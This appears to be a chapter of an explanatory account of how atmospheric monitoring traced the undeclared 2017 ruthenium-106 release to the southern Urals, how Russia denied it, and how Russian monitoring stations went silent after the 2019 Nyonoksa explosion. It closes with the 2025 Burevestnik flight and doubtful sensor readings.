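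These calculations narrow the source to a region rather than a building. Western and colleagues searched the whole globe in half-degree cells and also located the source in the southern Urals, but the cell containing Mayak was not the most likely one. They chose Mayak because they found no other plausible facility in the region. Another Russian nuclear site, Dimitrovgrad, lies about 700 kilometres further west, outside the best-fitting area. The ruthenium's age and chemistry suggested that it came from spent fuel, which only a few plants handle. The case for Mayak therefore combines that short list of plants with the fairly broad region found from weather records.

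The method also assumes the height of the release. Western and colleagues considered only releases in the lowest 250 metres of the atmosphere, so their search could not have found a satellite burning up on re-entry. Mountain readings help check this assumption. On 2 October the air on Sonnblick, a 3,105-metre Austrian peak, contained 0.17 mBq of ruthenium-106 per cubic metre, while the air at Klagenfurt in the valley contained 4.9 mBq, according to *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. Mountain stations in Bulgaria and Greece also recorded less than stations lower down. As with Chernobyl, this pattern fits a source on the ground.

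### Agreement on the place, disagreement on the size

In an earlier version of their study, Van Leuven and colleagues listed seven reconstructions, from teams led by Sørensen, Shershakov, Saunier, Western, Dumont Le Brazidec, Tichý and Tølløse.

| Reconstruction | Location | Total release (TBq) | Date in September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sørensen, 2018 | Mayak | 1,100 | 26 |
| Shershakov, 2019 | not given | not given | 25–26 |
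| Saunier and colleagues, 2019 | Mayak | 250 | 26 |
| Western and colleagues, 2020 | Mayak | 441 | 24 |
| Dumont Le Brazidec, 2021 | 55–56° N, 59–61° E | 200–450 | 25–26 |
| Tichý, 2021 | Mayak | 130–344 | 25–26 |
| Tølløse, 2021 | Mayak | 620 | 23–26 |

The seven results agree impressively on the place, but they are not fully independent. Several teams used largely the same air measurements, and Dumont Le Brazidec was also an author of the 2019 paper. The transport models and weather data did differ. *Adaptation of the RODOS system for analysis of possible sources of Ru-106* (2020) adds a check with Europe's nuclear emergency software, and its map of likely locations broadly resembles the others.

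Estimates of the release's size vary by almost a factor of ten. Western and colleagues give 441 ± 13 TBq and cite the 2019 estimate as 252 ± 13 TBq, so the two ranges are far apart. They acknowledge that their own range probably understates the uncertainty. They assumed that everything escaped within six hours, and their transport model left out deposition. Even the 441 TBq estimate amounts to only 3.6 grams of ruthenium-106.

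The follow-up by Saunier and colleagues shows how much the estimated release depends on choices analysts have to make. They kept the source at Mayak and repeated the fit 16 times, using two sets of weather data, four treatments of deposition and two measures of misfit. The estimates ranged from 115 to 581 TBq. The treatment of deposition made little difference, but the choice of misfit measure changed the estimate by a factor of about three.

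Ordinary squared differences give most weight to high concentrations. An error of 50 mBq in a reading of 100 adds 2,500 to the sum, while missing a reading of 1 mBq altogether adds only 1. With this measure, the simulation matched the high readings in Italy but predicted far too much ruthenium in Greece, Turkey and Siberia. Comparing the logarithms of the concentrations gives more weight to the low readings, and it led to smaller estimates of the release.

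The release date is less certain than the 2019 paper suggests. With French weather data and the logarithmic measure, the follow-up gives almost the same answer, about 247 TBq with 99 per cent of it released on 26 September. Data from the European weather centre ECMWF have a finer grid and matched the air measurements better. With those data, the main release moves to 24 or 25 September, and the totals from the logarithmic measure fall to between 115 and 167 TBq.

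Western and colleagues also favour an earlier date, citing a sample from Kyshtym, close to Mayak. It showed fallout of 50.7 Bq per square metre per day between 23 and 24 September, against 0.7 in August. A release on 26 September could not have caused that increase. The sample cannot fix the time more closely because nobody has published the hours when sampling began and ended.

### Why the highest reading was in Romania

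The highest concentration in the collection, 176 mBq per cubic metre, came from Zimnicea in southern Romania on 30 September. The highest value for the Urals on the map was 46 mBq per cubic metre, at Argayash near Mayak. If concentration simply decreased with distance from the source, Romania would look like the source.

However, the samples are not comparable. Romania had dozens of stations that took samples several times a day, according to *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (Physics Today, 2019), whereas many stations elsewhere changed their filters once a week. A weekly filter would have averaged twelve hours at 176 mBq down to 12.6 mBq, so frequent sampling at many places was much more likely to catch the peak. The filter at Argayash ran for about five days, which would also have averaged out a short peak, and a plume that has just left its source is still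 narrow enough to miss a nearby station.

The timing also counts against a Romanian source. According to Physics Today, the plume crossed the country from east to west between 29 September and 3 October. Odessa, to the east in Ukraine, recorded 45 mBq on a filter that ran from 28 to 30 September. Ruthenium from Romania could hardly have reached Odessa against an east wind, let alone the Urals.

As a rough calculation, 250 TBq spread evenly through a layer of air 100 kilometres long, 100 kilometres wide and one kilometre deep would give a concentration of 25 Bq per cubic metre, about 140 times the reading at Zimnicea. If the release had happened in Romania, at least some of the country's dozens of stations should have recorded far higher values. A much smaller release could explain the reading at Zimnicea, but not the ruthenium over the rest of Europe.

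The model results on whether the source was in Romania need careful interpretation. Van Leuven and colleagues searched a box that excludes Romania, and the 336-point area in the French follow-up begins just east of Zimnicea. The global search by Western and colleagues is better evidence because it covered Romania and did not place the source there.

### The June 2020 detections

Modellers had much less data on the traces of caesium and ruthenium found around the Baltic in June 2020. The IMS station in Stockholm detected them on 22 and 23 June. A few days later, the head of the CTBTO published a map of where the release could have taken place in the 72 hours before the detection. The area included parts of Scandinavia, the Baltic states and western Russia.

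The Dutch public health institute RIVM calculated that the air had come from the direction of western Russia. When journalists took this to mean the source was Russian, the institute replied that it could not name a country. The Russian operator of the Leningrad and Kola nuclear power stations said both were working normally.

The isotopes detected in 2020 indicated a reactor, but Sweden, Finland and Russia all had working reactors in or near the area on the map. In 2017 the best-fitting region contained only one obvious candidate, so locating the source to within a few hundred kilometres was enough to suggest a particular plant. In 2020 the same accuracy would have left several candidates, and the detections were too few and too weak to achieve even that. No operator has publicly acknowledged the 2020 release.

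## The 2017 ruthenium cloud and Russia's denial

In October 2017, European laboratories traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals in less than a week. Almost two years later, Russia still denied that any of its plants had released it.

### The first week

On Monday, 2 October, a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five monitoring network that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air at more than 1 millibecquerel (mBq) per cubic metre. Most European laboratories change their weekly filters on Mondays, so others could check for it at once. Later that day the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported 1 to 10 mBq per cubic metre, according to *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. These concentrations were at least a hundred times the lowest level the network's laboratories can typically detect, and their presence in several countries suggested a large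 release.

National authorities began to inform the public two days later. On 5 October a spokesman for BfS, Germany's radiation protection office, said that the source was unknown but that calculations pointed to eastern Europe, according to Associated Press' *Spike in airborne radioactivity detected in Europe* (2017). The news agency NucNet reported that the French institute IRSN named the southern Urals the next day and that BfS expected an explanation from Russia. On 8 October the German Federal Environment Ministry's *Source of the ruthenium-106 detected in Europe probably located in Southern Urals* (2017) gave the same region as the most likely source but did not rule out other parts of southern Russia.

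IRSN published a fuller analysis, *Detection of ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2017), on 9 November. It used 368 measurements from 28 countries, estimated the release at 100 to 300 TBq, and placed the source somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. IRSN also concluded that if such an accident had happened in France, the authorities would have had to protect people within a few kilometres of the site, and some food would have exceeded the legal limit for tens of kilometres around.

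### The IAEA asks its members

On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for measurements and for any source they knew of. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that 36 countries sent measurements and none acknowledged an event on its territory. The agency circulated a summary to governments on 13 October, and somebody leaked it.

Russia contributed few measurements to the summary. Nuclear Engineering International counts two Russian results, a clean sample from Yekaterinburg on 1 October and a minimal level in St Petersburg on 4 October. Safecast, a volunteer monitoring group, counts six Russian measurement points. The Yekaterinburg sample proves little because the plume had already reached Romania by then.

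The IAEA said it could not draw conclusions about the location "without factual reporting from a State of the origin of the release". It could not check what governments told it, so a government that had suffered an accident could keep the IAEA from identifying the source by denying that the accident had happened.

Russian denials had begun by then. On 9 October, the authorities in Chelyabinsk, the region where Mayak is, and in neighbouring Sverdlovsk ruled out a release. Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, then cited data from the Russian weather service, Roshydromet. According to The Watchers (2017), Rosatom said these data showed no ruthenium-106 in Russia between 25 September and 7 October except in St Petersburg. The Moscow Times (2017) adds that Rosatom described the ruthenium as natural background radiation, although ruthenium-106 is an artificial isotope.

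### Roshydromet's data

Roshydromet's own figures contradicted Rosatom. Its samples from late September showed 76.1 mBq per cubic metre at Argayash and 52.3 mBq at Novogorny, both close to Mayak. Roshydromet described these levels, 986 and 440 times those of the previous month, as "extremely high contamination".

Those multiples, which newspapers repeated widely, are misleading. Dividing 76.1 mBq by 986 gives a normal level of 0.08 mBq, but air does not normally contain measurable ruthenium-106. The comparison was probably with the air's total beta activity, which comes from all beta-emitting isotopes. This might also explain why Masson and colleagues list only 46 mBq of ruthenium for Argayash.

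The figures attracted international attention on 20 and 21 November, and some people accused Roshydromet of a cover-up. Its head, Maxim Yakovenko, replied that the data had been on its website since 13 October. His reply had some merit, and a deputy governor of Chelyabinsk had also mentioned ruthenium at a press briefing on 20 October. But Rosatom did not correct its statement, and few people abroad would have looked for the data in a routine table on a Russian website.

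Roshydromet also described the plume's route. It detected ruthenium decay products in Tatarstan on 26 and 27 September, and heavy contamination at Volgograd and Rostov-on-Don on 27 and 28 September. Most European countries recorded the plume from 29 September to 3 October. Roshydromet said unusual weather had carried air from the southern Urals and southern Siberia to the Mediterranean and then north. Germany's BfS said in *Release of ruthenium-106 in the southern Ural Mountains* (2017) that these data supported its own calculations. Yakovenko maintained that the data did not show where the source was.

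### No accident at Mayak

Mayak denied any involvement on 21 November. On 8 December a commission that included Rosatom and the Nuclear Safety Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences (IBRAE) cleared the plant. According to Michigan Public's *Russia's Nuclear Industry Tries To Dispel Fears Over Mysterious Radioactive Cloud* (2017), the commission found no abnormal ruthenium at the plant, no malfunction in its monitoring systems, and no trace of the isotope in 250 employees. In a 2019 statement reproduced in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, Rosatom added that a release of 250 TBq would have triggered alarms and an evacuation.

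These would be strong arguments if outsiders could check them. Rosatom said that an independent laboratory had tested the employees, but the other evidence came from the plant, its owner or the Russian regulator. Mayak employed about 12,000 people in 2014, so the 250 employees tested were roughly 2 per cent of the workforce. They included people from the radiochemistry plant, which makes the result more relevant, but gas released through a tall chimney does not necessarily expose people inside the building.

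The soil measurements around Mayak are harder to reconcile with the plant being the source. Rafael Arutyunyan, IBRAE's deputy director, said that a release there would have left concentrations "hundreds of thousands of times the norm" in the surrounding soil, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Masson and colleagues found that most of the highest recorded deposits were within 20 kilometres of Mayak, but they reached only 343 Bq per square metre. In December 2017 the French group CRIIRAD sampled soil at eight places, none closer than about 16 kilometres. Only one sample, from west-south-west of the plant, contained an abnormal amount of ruthenium, estimated at 580 to 1,200 Bq per square metre.

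If 1 per cent of 250 TBq had settled evenly within 20 kilometres, it would have left roughly 2,000 Bq per square metre. Either less than 1 per cent settled there, or most of it fell in a narrow strip that the samplers missed. Both are plausible, because very fine particles settle slowly in dry weather and a fresh plume is narrow. Masson and colleagues concede that the deposits are lower than one might expect from a major release, and that a single high sample does not prove the ruthenium came from Mayak. However, that sample came from the direction the plume probably took. At Bugulma, 530 kilometres away in the same direction, ruthenium fell between 26 and 28 September.

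In Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content*, Mayak also argued that neither of two possible accidents fit the measurements. It said that damaged or reprocessed fuel would have released dozens of other radionuclides, and that a broken ruthenium source would have been too weak to detect beyond 500 kilometres. The second argument is sound. A typical source contains 1 to 10 curies (0.037 to 0.37 TBq), so it would take roughly 700 to 7,000 of them to reach 250 TBq. The first argument does not rule out reprocessing, because ruthenium can escape from it as a gas, without the other elements.

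After the cerium hypothesis appeared in print, Rosatom said that Mayak's work on the cerium project from August to November 2017 had involved only a rare-earth concentrate with barely detectable ruthenium. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Rosatom also said that ruthenium-bearing liquids from an earlier stage had gone back into storage in July. If that is true, the cerium production line was probably not the source in September. But the project would still have produced ruthenium-bearing liquids about two months before the release, and Rosatom's account does not rule out an accident in storage. Georg Steinhauser, who co-led the 2019 study, told Physics Today that he suspected a fire or explosion had heated ruthenium compounds already separated from the fuel.

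### A satellite, or another country

The December commission suggested that a satellite carrying a ruthenium source had burned up in the atmosphere. Arutyunyan argued that this would explain why the ruthenium had spread so widely.

Two months earlier, IRSN's *Detection of ruthenium 106 in the air in the east and southeast* (2017), dated 9 October, had also listed satellite generators among the possible sources. The IAEA then investigated and concluded that no satellite containing ruthenium-106 had come down in that period, and IRSN dropped the hypothesis in November. Several space organisations also said no satellite was missing.

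A secret satellite might not appear in such records, so the physical evidence matters more. The low readings at mountain stations suggest a source on the ground. Russian experts pointed to descending air over the Chelyabinsk region in late September, which might have brought material down. Air from the stratosphere would also have brought extra beryllium-7, which forms at high altitude, but Masson and colleagues report that beryllium-7 stayed near its usual level. The young age of the ruthenium also counts against a satellite.

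Mayak also suggested in its statement that the source lay elsewhere. It said that ruthenium had appeared simultaneously and at similar levels in western Europe, Tatarstan, Volgograd and the southern Urals, and that concentrations had been extremely high in Slovakia and Romania. But Roshydromet's dates show that the plume reached Russian regions two or three days before most of Europe. The highest Slovak value that Masson and colleagues list is 16 mBq, about a third of their value for Argayash.

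The source could not have been in Romania, although Romania recorded the highest concentration. The plume was already about 600 kilometres wide when it crossed the country, and many stations detected it at the same time. A plume has to travel far to become that wide.

### The international commission

In December 2017, IBRAE set up a second commission, initiated by its scientific leader, Leonid Bolshov, and by Viktor Ivanov, head of Russia's scientific commission on radiation protection. Its members came from Russia, France, Germany, Finland, Sweden, Norway and Britain. Rosatom and the Russian nuclear regulator, Rostechnadzor, agreed to supply information.

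At the commission's first meeting, in Moscow on 31 January 2018, the national experts presented their measurements and simulations, and Rostechnadzor reported on its inspections. IBRAE's *Meeting of the International Independent Scientific Commission for investigation of Ru-106 case* (2018) lists eleven conclusions. The members agreed that there had been about 100 TBq of ruthenium in the air, that no health effects were expected, and that the isotopes matched fresh spent fuel. They excluded a medical source. The national simulations agreed with one another, but the commission considered them too uncertain to locate the source. It noted that Rostechnadzor had found nothing unusual at Mayak or Dimitrovgrad between August and November, and it asked for more measurements in the Chelyabinsk region.

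Participants gave different accounts of what they had agreed. IRSN's *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018) says that the commission shared IRSN's view that a satellite could not have been the source, and that it accepted an incident during the treatment of spent fuel as a hypothesis. IBRAE's list contains neither point. IRSN also named Mayak as one possible site, which it had not done in its November report.

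At the commission's second meeting, on 11 April, Russian experts presented many soil measurements from the southern Urals and a database of all the available results. The foreign experts took these home to analyse, according to BfS's *Second Meeting of the Commission of Inquiry on Ruthenium* (2018). The commission concluded that the data were insufficient to verify any of the proposed explanations.

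Jean-Luc Lachaume, who had presented the French findings, later told Physics Today that all the foreign members placed the source in the region around Mayak, but the Russian members disagreed. He did not expect the commission to meet again or publish a final report. ENSREG, the European regulators' joint group, reported on its page *Release of Ruthenium-106* that European regulators had asked their Russian counterpart whether experts could take measurements on site and had received no positive answer. At the time, ENSREG was also still waiting for IBRAE to answer technical questions from four European members.

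Rosatom nevertheless cited the commission in its defence. It said in 2019 that experts from an "independent international inquiry" had inspected Mayak in 2017 and found no sign of an accident. But the commission first met in 2018, and its published conclusions mention only Rostechnadzor's inspections. Rosatom also said the inquiry had found that an accidental release was inconsistent with the facts, a much stronger claim than the inconclusive result of the April meeting.

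### Why the denial held

Any danger was close to the source. An adult who breathed air with Romania's peak concentration for a whole day would have inhaled about 3.5 Bq of ruthenium, a thousandth of the activity of the potassium-40 already in the body. European authorities rightly told the public not to worry, but the low risk also gave their governments little reason to press Russia. In 1986 Sweden had needed to know whether more radioactivity was coming, but by the time IRSN published its November 2017 report, the ruthenium had disappeared from Europe's air.

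Greenpeace Russia petitioned the prosecutor general to investigate. Rosatom invited the world's media to visit the plant, which it called "the cradle of ruthenium", but chose 20 reporters, all from little-known regional outlets, according to Bellona's *Experts say large uncertainties still loom around possible radioactive leak* (2018). Michigan Public reported that foreign correspondents would have to wait up to two months for security clearance.

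No international body could settle the question without Russia's cooperation. Lachaume thought the accident would probably rate 4 or 5 on the IAEA's seven-level scale of nuclear events, on which Three Mile Island was a 5. But the agency does not rate an event until the country concerned reports it, so the 2017 release has no rating.

The evidence also left room for denial. It indicated a region, a type of fuel and a few days in September, which together made Mayak by far the most likely source, but it did not show which building the ruthenium had escaped from, what had gone wrong or who had known. Bolshov could therefore accept the 2019 study's data and still reject its conclusions. Someone with inside knowledge could have supplied the missing details, but the one scientist from Mayak's town whom Nuclear Engineering International quoted was certain that there had been no accident.

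Later studies of the isotopes and weather data have not filled those gaps either, because they did not use records from inside the plant. Van Leuven and colleagues still called the release "undeclared" in the title of their 2025 paper.

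## Nyonoksa, 2019: when the accused state runs the sensors

The ruthenium cloud of 2017 drifted over most of Europe, so Russia could not control who measured it. On 8 August 2019, an explosion near Nyonoksa, a navy missile range on the White Sea, produced a plume that stayed almost entirely over Russia. Several stations of the International Monitoring System (IMS) lay in its path, but the Russian Defence Ministry runs both those stations and the range where the explosion happened. Within five days, five of the seven Russian stations that sample air for radioactivity had stopped sending data to the CTBTO in Vienna.

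Krzyzaniak (2019) lists the official statements. On the day of the accident, the ministry reported two deaths and a fire during the test of a liquid-fuelled engine, and said that radiation was normal. On 10 August, Rosatom announced that five of its employees had died in a test on an offshore platform that involved "isotopic sources of fuel". Outsiders could check parts of this account without data from the stations that had stopped transmitting.

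### The blast and the radiation in Severodvinsk

NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that monitors the test ban, used sound to time the explosion at 06:00 UTC (09:00 local time) in *New data sheds further light on description of incidents reported in North-Russia*. An infrasound station at Bardufoss, about 1,000 kilometres away, registered the blast. Seismometers also registered it, so it must have been in contact with the ground or with water, which fits an accident on a floating platform. The CTBTO confirmed that three seismic stations and one infrasound station of the IMS had recorded the explosion, according to a post reproduced by NZ Herald.

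NORSAR also reported a second explosion two hours after the first and thought it the likely source of the radiation. By 27 August it had backed away from this claim, according to The Moscow Times' *Norway Nuclear Monitor Backtracks on Theory of Second Russia Blast* (2019). The directions from which the two signals reached Bardufoss differed by only one or two degrees. At 1,000 kilometres, that is a sideways distance of 17 to 35 kilometres, so the accident site was a natural guess for the second signal's source. But the line from Bardufoss to Nyonoksa crosses northern Finland, and data from more stations suggested that the signal might have come from mining there.

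The radiation reached Severodvinsk, a city of 190,000 people about 25 kilometres east of the range, around midday. According to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, the normal dose rate there is about 0.11 microsieverts per hour. One gauge peaked at 2 microsieverts per hour between 11:50 and 12:30, and all the gauges were back to normal by 14:00. A breeze of about 8 kilometres an hour would have carried a plume released at 9:00 to the city by midday, so a later explosion isn't needed to explain the rise.

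An hour of exposure at the peak radiation level would have added a dose of about 2 microsieverts, roughly what people receive from natural sources in six hours. In *No health impact after the brief radioactive spike in Arkhangelsk* (2019), Norway's radiation protection authority (DSA) saw no danger to the city's residents.

The city administration had reported the rise in radiation on its website the same day, contradicting the Defence Ministry. The notice disappeared that evening, but journalists had already quoted the city's spokeswoman, and the next day pharmacies in two nearby towns reported a run on iodine tablets. On 13 August Roshydromet confirmed the increase and put it at up to 16 times the normal level.

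### Fresh fission products

On 26 August, Roshydromet named four fission products it had detected in Severodvinsk on the day of the accident: strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. Barium-139 is the most informative because its half-life is 83 minutes, so less than a hundred-thousandth of it remains after a day. An isotope power source gets its heat from the decay of a long-lived isotope such as plutonium-238 and produces no meaningful amount of barium-139. So a chain reaction must have taken place that morning.

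Barium-139 decays so quickly that Roshydromet must have measured its sample within about a day of the explosion to find any. So it could have known about the chain reaction more than two weeks before it published the list.

According to the University of Vienna page, it is unclear why only these four isotopes were detected. One possible reason is that all four form from krypton and xenon isotopes with half-lives of less than a minute. If the damaged fuel released mainly gas, the gas would have decayed into strontium and barium on its way to the city, while most of the solid fission products stayed behind. A gas cloud would also explain why radiation levels fell back so quickly.

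Doctors at the regional hospital in Arkhangelsk told The Moscow Times anonymously that nobody had warned them they would be treating people exposed to radiation. Krzyzaniak notes that the independent expert Cheryl Rofer considered some details of that report dubious. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that one doctor had caesium-137 in his body. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (Hecla and Kemp, 2026) treats the caesium as a sign of a reactor accident. The caesium is a much weaker sign than the barium, because caesium-137 also comes from old fallout and the amount in the doctor's body is not public.

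### Iodine in Norway

The Norwegian air sampler at Svanhovd, near the Russian border, collected a little iodine-131 between 9 and 12 August. In *Tiny amounts of radioactive iodine in air measured in Finnmark* (2019), the Norwegian authority, DSA, declined to count this as confirmation of the accident. Its stations detect iodine six to eight times a year, usually from an unknown source. At that rate, the chance of a detection in any given week is about one in eight.

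The filter contained no other artificial isotopes, which suggests the source was a factory that makes radioactive medicines. The weather also made Nyonoksa a less likely source. In The Barents Observer's *Norway finds minor radioactive substances in air near border to Russia*, a local representative of the authority said that the wind had been from the north on 8 and 9 August and that Finland had found nothing. A connection is still possible, because iodine was reported on the southern coast of the Kola Peninsula, between Nyonoksa and Norway.

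### What exploded

Rosatom's "isotopic" source initially seemed plausible to some outsiders. According to the University of Vienna page, cobalt-60 gives off about 20 watts per gram, so 100 kilograms would supply 2 megawatts of heat, perhaps enough for a cruise missile. The fission products that Roshydromet later reported were strong evidence against this idea. Even before that report, Vyacheslav Solovyov, scientific director of the institute where the dead men had worked, had compared their project to NASA's Kilopower, a small reactor.

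Analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded that Russia had been testing the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Vladimir Putin had announced in March 2018. They based this on satellite images and on ship-tracking data, which showed a Rosatom ship for carrying nuclear cargo near the site. On 21 August, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, appeared to confirm that the weapon was a nuclear-powered missile.

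American officials agreed that the missile was involved, but they attributed the accident to its recovery rather than to a test. A person who knew the US intelligence assessment told CNBC that a crew was salvaging a missile from the seabed after an earlier test when an explosion on one of the recovery vessels set off a reaction in the missile's core (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Intel Sheds Light on Russian Explosion*). In October a State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, said publicly that the missile had lain in the White Sea since a failed test early in 2018. Hecla and Kemp also describe a criticality accident, an unintended chain reaction, during recovery.

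The isotopes fit the recovery account only if a chain reaction restarted that day. A core shut down since early 2018 would have had no strontium-91 or barium-139 left, and practically no barium-140, whose half-life is 12.8 days, so breaking it open could not explain the measurements. An explosion on deck could conceivably have restarted the reaction, because a compact core of highly enriched uranium can become critical if something moves its control elements or compresses it. But a fresh reactor under test would have released the same four isotopes, and the American government has not published its evidence for the recovery account.

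A core that had run in an earlier test would also contain longer-lived isotopes from that run, such as cerium-144 and caesium-137. Their activity relative to barium-140 could indicate whether all the fission had happened on 8 August. Roshydromet named the isotopes in its announcement but did not give the ratios needed for this comparison.

### The silent stations

The IMS stations on the plume's route could have provided those ratios. Lassina Zerbo, the head of the CTBTO, published a simulation of the plume on 18 August. The table lists when the plume would have reached the stations, according to the University of Vienna page's interpretation of the simulation, and when the stations stopped transmitting.

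| Station | Simulated arrival | Stopped sending | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | after 20 August, date unclear |
| Kirov | 11 August | 10 August | after 20 August, date unclear |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | accounts differ |
| Peleduy | not given | 13 August | by 20 August |
| Bilibino | outside the map | 13 August | by 20 August |

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the Dubna and Kirov stations had "communication and network issues", a CTBTO spokeswoman said in a Reuters report carried by The Fiji Times. On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said instead that sending the data was voluntary and that weapons development was none of the CTBTO's business. That would be an odd answer if the stations had only had a technical fault, but it does not prove that anyone switched them off. Peskov said the same day that he did not know whom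 the stations reported to.

Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino had resumed and were "backfilling" data, or sending what they had stored during the interruption. He praised the Russian operators' cooperation, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019). The CTBTO did not comment that day on the other stations. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* lists a station in the Altai region, where Zalesovo is, as one of the two that had resumed, but Zerbo's own list is more reliable.

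At least some of the missing data were therefore being sent to Vienna within a week. It is not publicly known whether the data from Dubna and Kirov, the stations that mattered most, ever arrived. Anne Pellegrino of the Middlebury Institute thought the stations had probably kept recording without transmitting (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019, *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*). Even if all the data had arrived, they would not have become public as a result.

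### The odds of a coincidence

Stations do break down, so the outages might have had nothing to do with the explosion. Suppose that each of the seven Russian stations has a probability *p* of failing in any given week, whatever happens to the others. The probability that exactly *k* of them fail is

P(k) = C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* stations out of seven. There are 21 ways to choose five, so with p = 0.05 the probability of exactly five failures is

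21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² ≈ 0.0000059.

Adding the chances of six and seven failures raises this to 0.000006, or about once in 3,200 years. If a typical outage lasts about a week, 0.05 is a reasonable value because it roughly matches the share of data that IMS particle stations failed to deliver in 2024. The next table also gives results for much less reliable stations.

| Weekly failure probability of one station | Two or more fail | Four or more fail | Five or more fail |
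|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 0.019% | 0.0006% |
| 0.10 | 15% | 0.27% | 0.018% |
| 0.20 | 42% | 3.3% | 0.47% |

If each station independently has a 5% chance of failing in a given week (p = 0.05), two or more will fail in the same week about twice a year. When only Dubna and Kirov were silent, a coincidence was still fairly easy to believe, although the chance of those two in particular failing in the same week was just 1 in 400. A coincidence became harder to believe after 13 August. *Guest Post* (Pollack, 2019) reports that Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a physicist at the Middlebury Institute, did a similar calculation and found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently go quiet within days of each other.

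This does not show that somebody ordered the stations off. The calculation multiplies the individual probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Seven stations with one operator could all stop reporting because of one broken satellite link, data centre fault, bad software update or unpaid bill. Nuclear safety engineers face the same problem with backup pumps and generators, and Atwood (1987) covers how to estimate the rate of such multiple failures.

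Suppose that, in addition to independent failures, a shock hits the whole system once in 1,000 weeks and disables each station with a probability of 0.7. At least five of the seven stations then fail in 65 per cent of shocks, which gives a weekly probability of 0.00065. This is about a hundred times the figure for independent failures alone, and it involves no bad intent. A shared cause is therefore very likely, but on this calculation it could be either a network fault or an order.

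Timing helps to distinguish them. A network fault would have had to occur by chance in the days after a nuclear accident, affecting Dubna and Kirov on one date and three Siberian and far eastern stations three days later. Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo each stopped at about the time the plume was due. The stations at Ussuriysk and in Kamchatka, which Meduza places well away from the plume, kept running.

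If someone had thought beforehand that the ministry had only a one-in-ten chance of cutting the stations off after an accident like this, the outages should make an order roughly 150 times as likely as the network fault in the model. The exact number depends on invented inputs, but an innocent explanation is plausible only if those inputs strongly favour it. Bilibino's outage is harder to explain by an order, because the station was far from the simulated plume and came back quickly. It may have been an ordinary failure, or the operators may have switched off more than they needed to.

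### What the silence concealed

By the time Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting, other sensors had recorded the explosion, the city had reported the radiation, and Rosatom had admitted the deaths. Switching off the stations could not hide the accident and drew more attention to it. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute counted this as a benefit of verification, which can make guilty parties act guilty.

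The missing data would probably have given foreign monitors detailed knowledge of the device. A daily filter from Dubna could have shown many isotopes and their ratios, and perhaps traces of the reactor's fuel and structure. Pollack suggests that Russia may have wanted to keep the engine's design secret or to avoid embarrassment and alarm at home. Protecting the design better explains why the stations sent no data even after the public had learned of the accident. It also fits Roshydromet's list, which confirmed fission but allowed few further conclusions.

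The silence was effective because stations outside Russia were poorly placed to detect the plume. In the simulation, the first IMS station it reached outside Russia was Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia, on 18 August, ten days after the explosion. NORSAR's station on Spitsbergen was upwind and could not have detected anything. A few Russian stations therefore held most of the useful evidence, whereas in 2017 dozens of foreign laboratories had filters that Russia could not withhold.

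### The Burevestnik flight of October 2025

Six years later Russia announced a successful flight of the same missile. General Valery Gerasimov told Putin it had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. The Norwegian government confirmed a launch from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*. Five days after the flight, DSA said its stations had measured nothing abnormal.

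The lack of detections in Norway is poor evidence that the missile released very little or that its reactor never ran. The Barents Observer's *No radiation measured in Norway after Putin's Burevestnik missile allegedly flew* also reports DSA's caveats. Staff change the filters once a week, on different days at different stations, so some of the relevant filters may still have been in use. Apart from Svalbard, the nearest station was about 900 kilometres from the launch pad.

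The physics is a bigger obstacle. Hecla and Kemp estimated the missile's size from official videos and concluded that air probably flows straight through its reactor, which produces about 4.3 megawatts of heat in cruising flight. Neutrons that leak out of such a reactor make the surrounding air radioactive, at more than about 5 TBq per megawatt-hour in their simulations. A flight of 15 hours would then produce at least

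4.3 × 15 × 5 ≈ 320 TBq.

That is more activity than the French estimate for the 2017 ruthenium release, but at least 95 per cent of what remains after an hour is argon-41, which has a half-life of 1.8 hours. In a wind of 10 metres per second, air takes 25 hours to travel 900 kilometres. By then only about one part in 14,000 of the argon-41 would be left, and because argon is a gas, it passes through particle filters. The Norwegian filters therefore could not have detected the main product of a normal flight even if the wind had blown directly towards them.

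The filters might have caught fission products that escaped from the fuel, or particles worn off the engine. Hecla and Kemp did not estimate how much of either would have been released, because that depends on unknown details of the design. Clean filters from the right days would therefore be evidence against a badly leaking or burning reactor, but they would not show that the missile had flown without a reactor. An aircraft close to the flight path would have had a much better chance of detecting the argon. Flight-tracking data showed American WC-135 planes, which collect radioactive debris, moving to the region around the time of the test, but any results are not public.

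### Doubtful readings from the Chernobyl zone

Sensors can also produce readings that no outsider can verify. In January 2020 a gauge in Severodvinsk showed 0.3 microsieverts per hour, nearly three times the usual level, and city officials blamed a technical error, according to Meduza's *Radiation spike recorded in Severodvinsk; officials point to broken detector* (2020). They may well have been right, but people had less reason to believe them after the deleted notice of August 2019.

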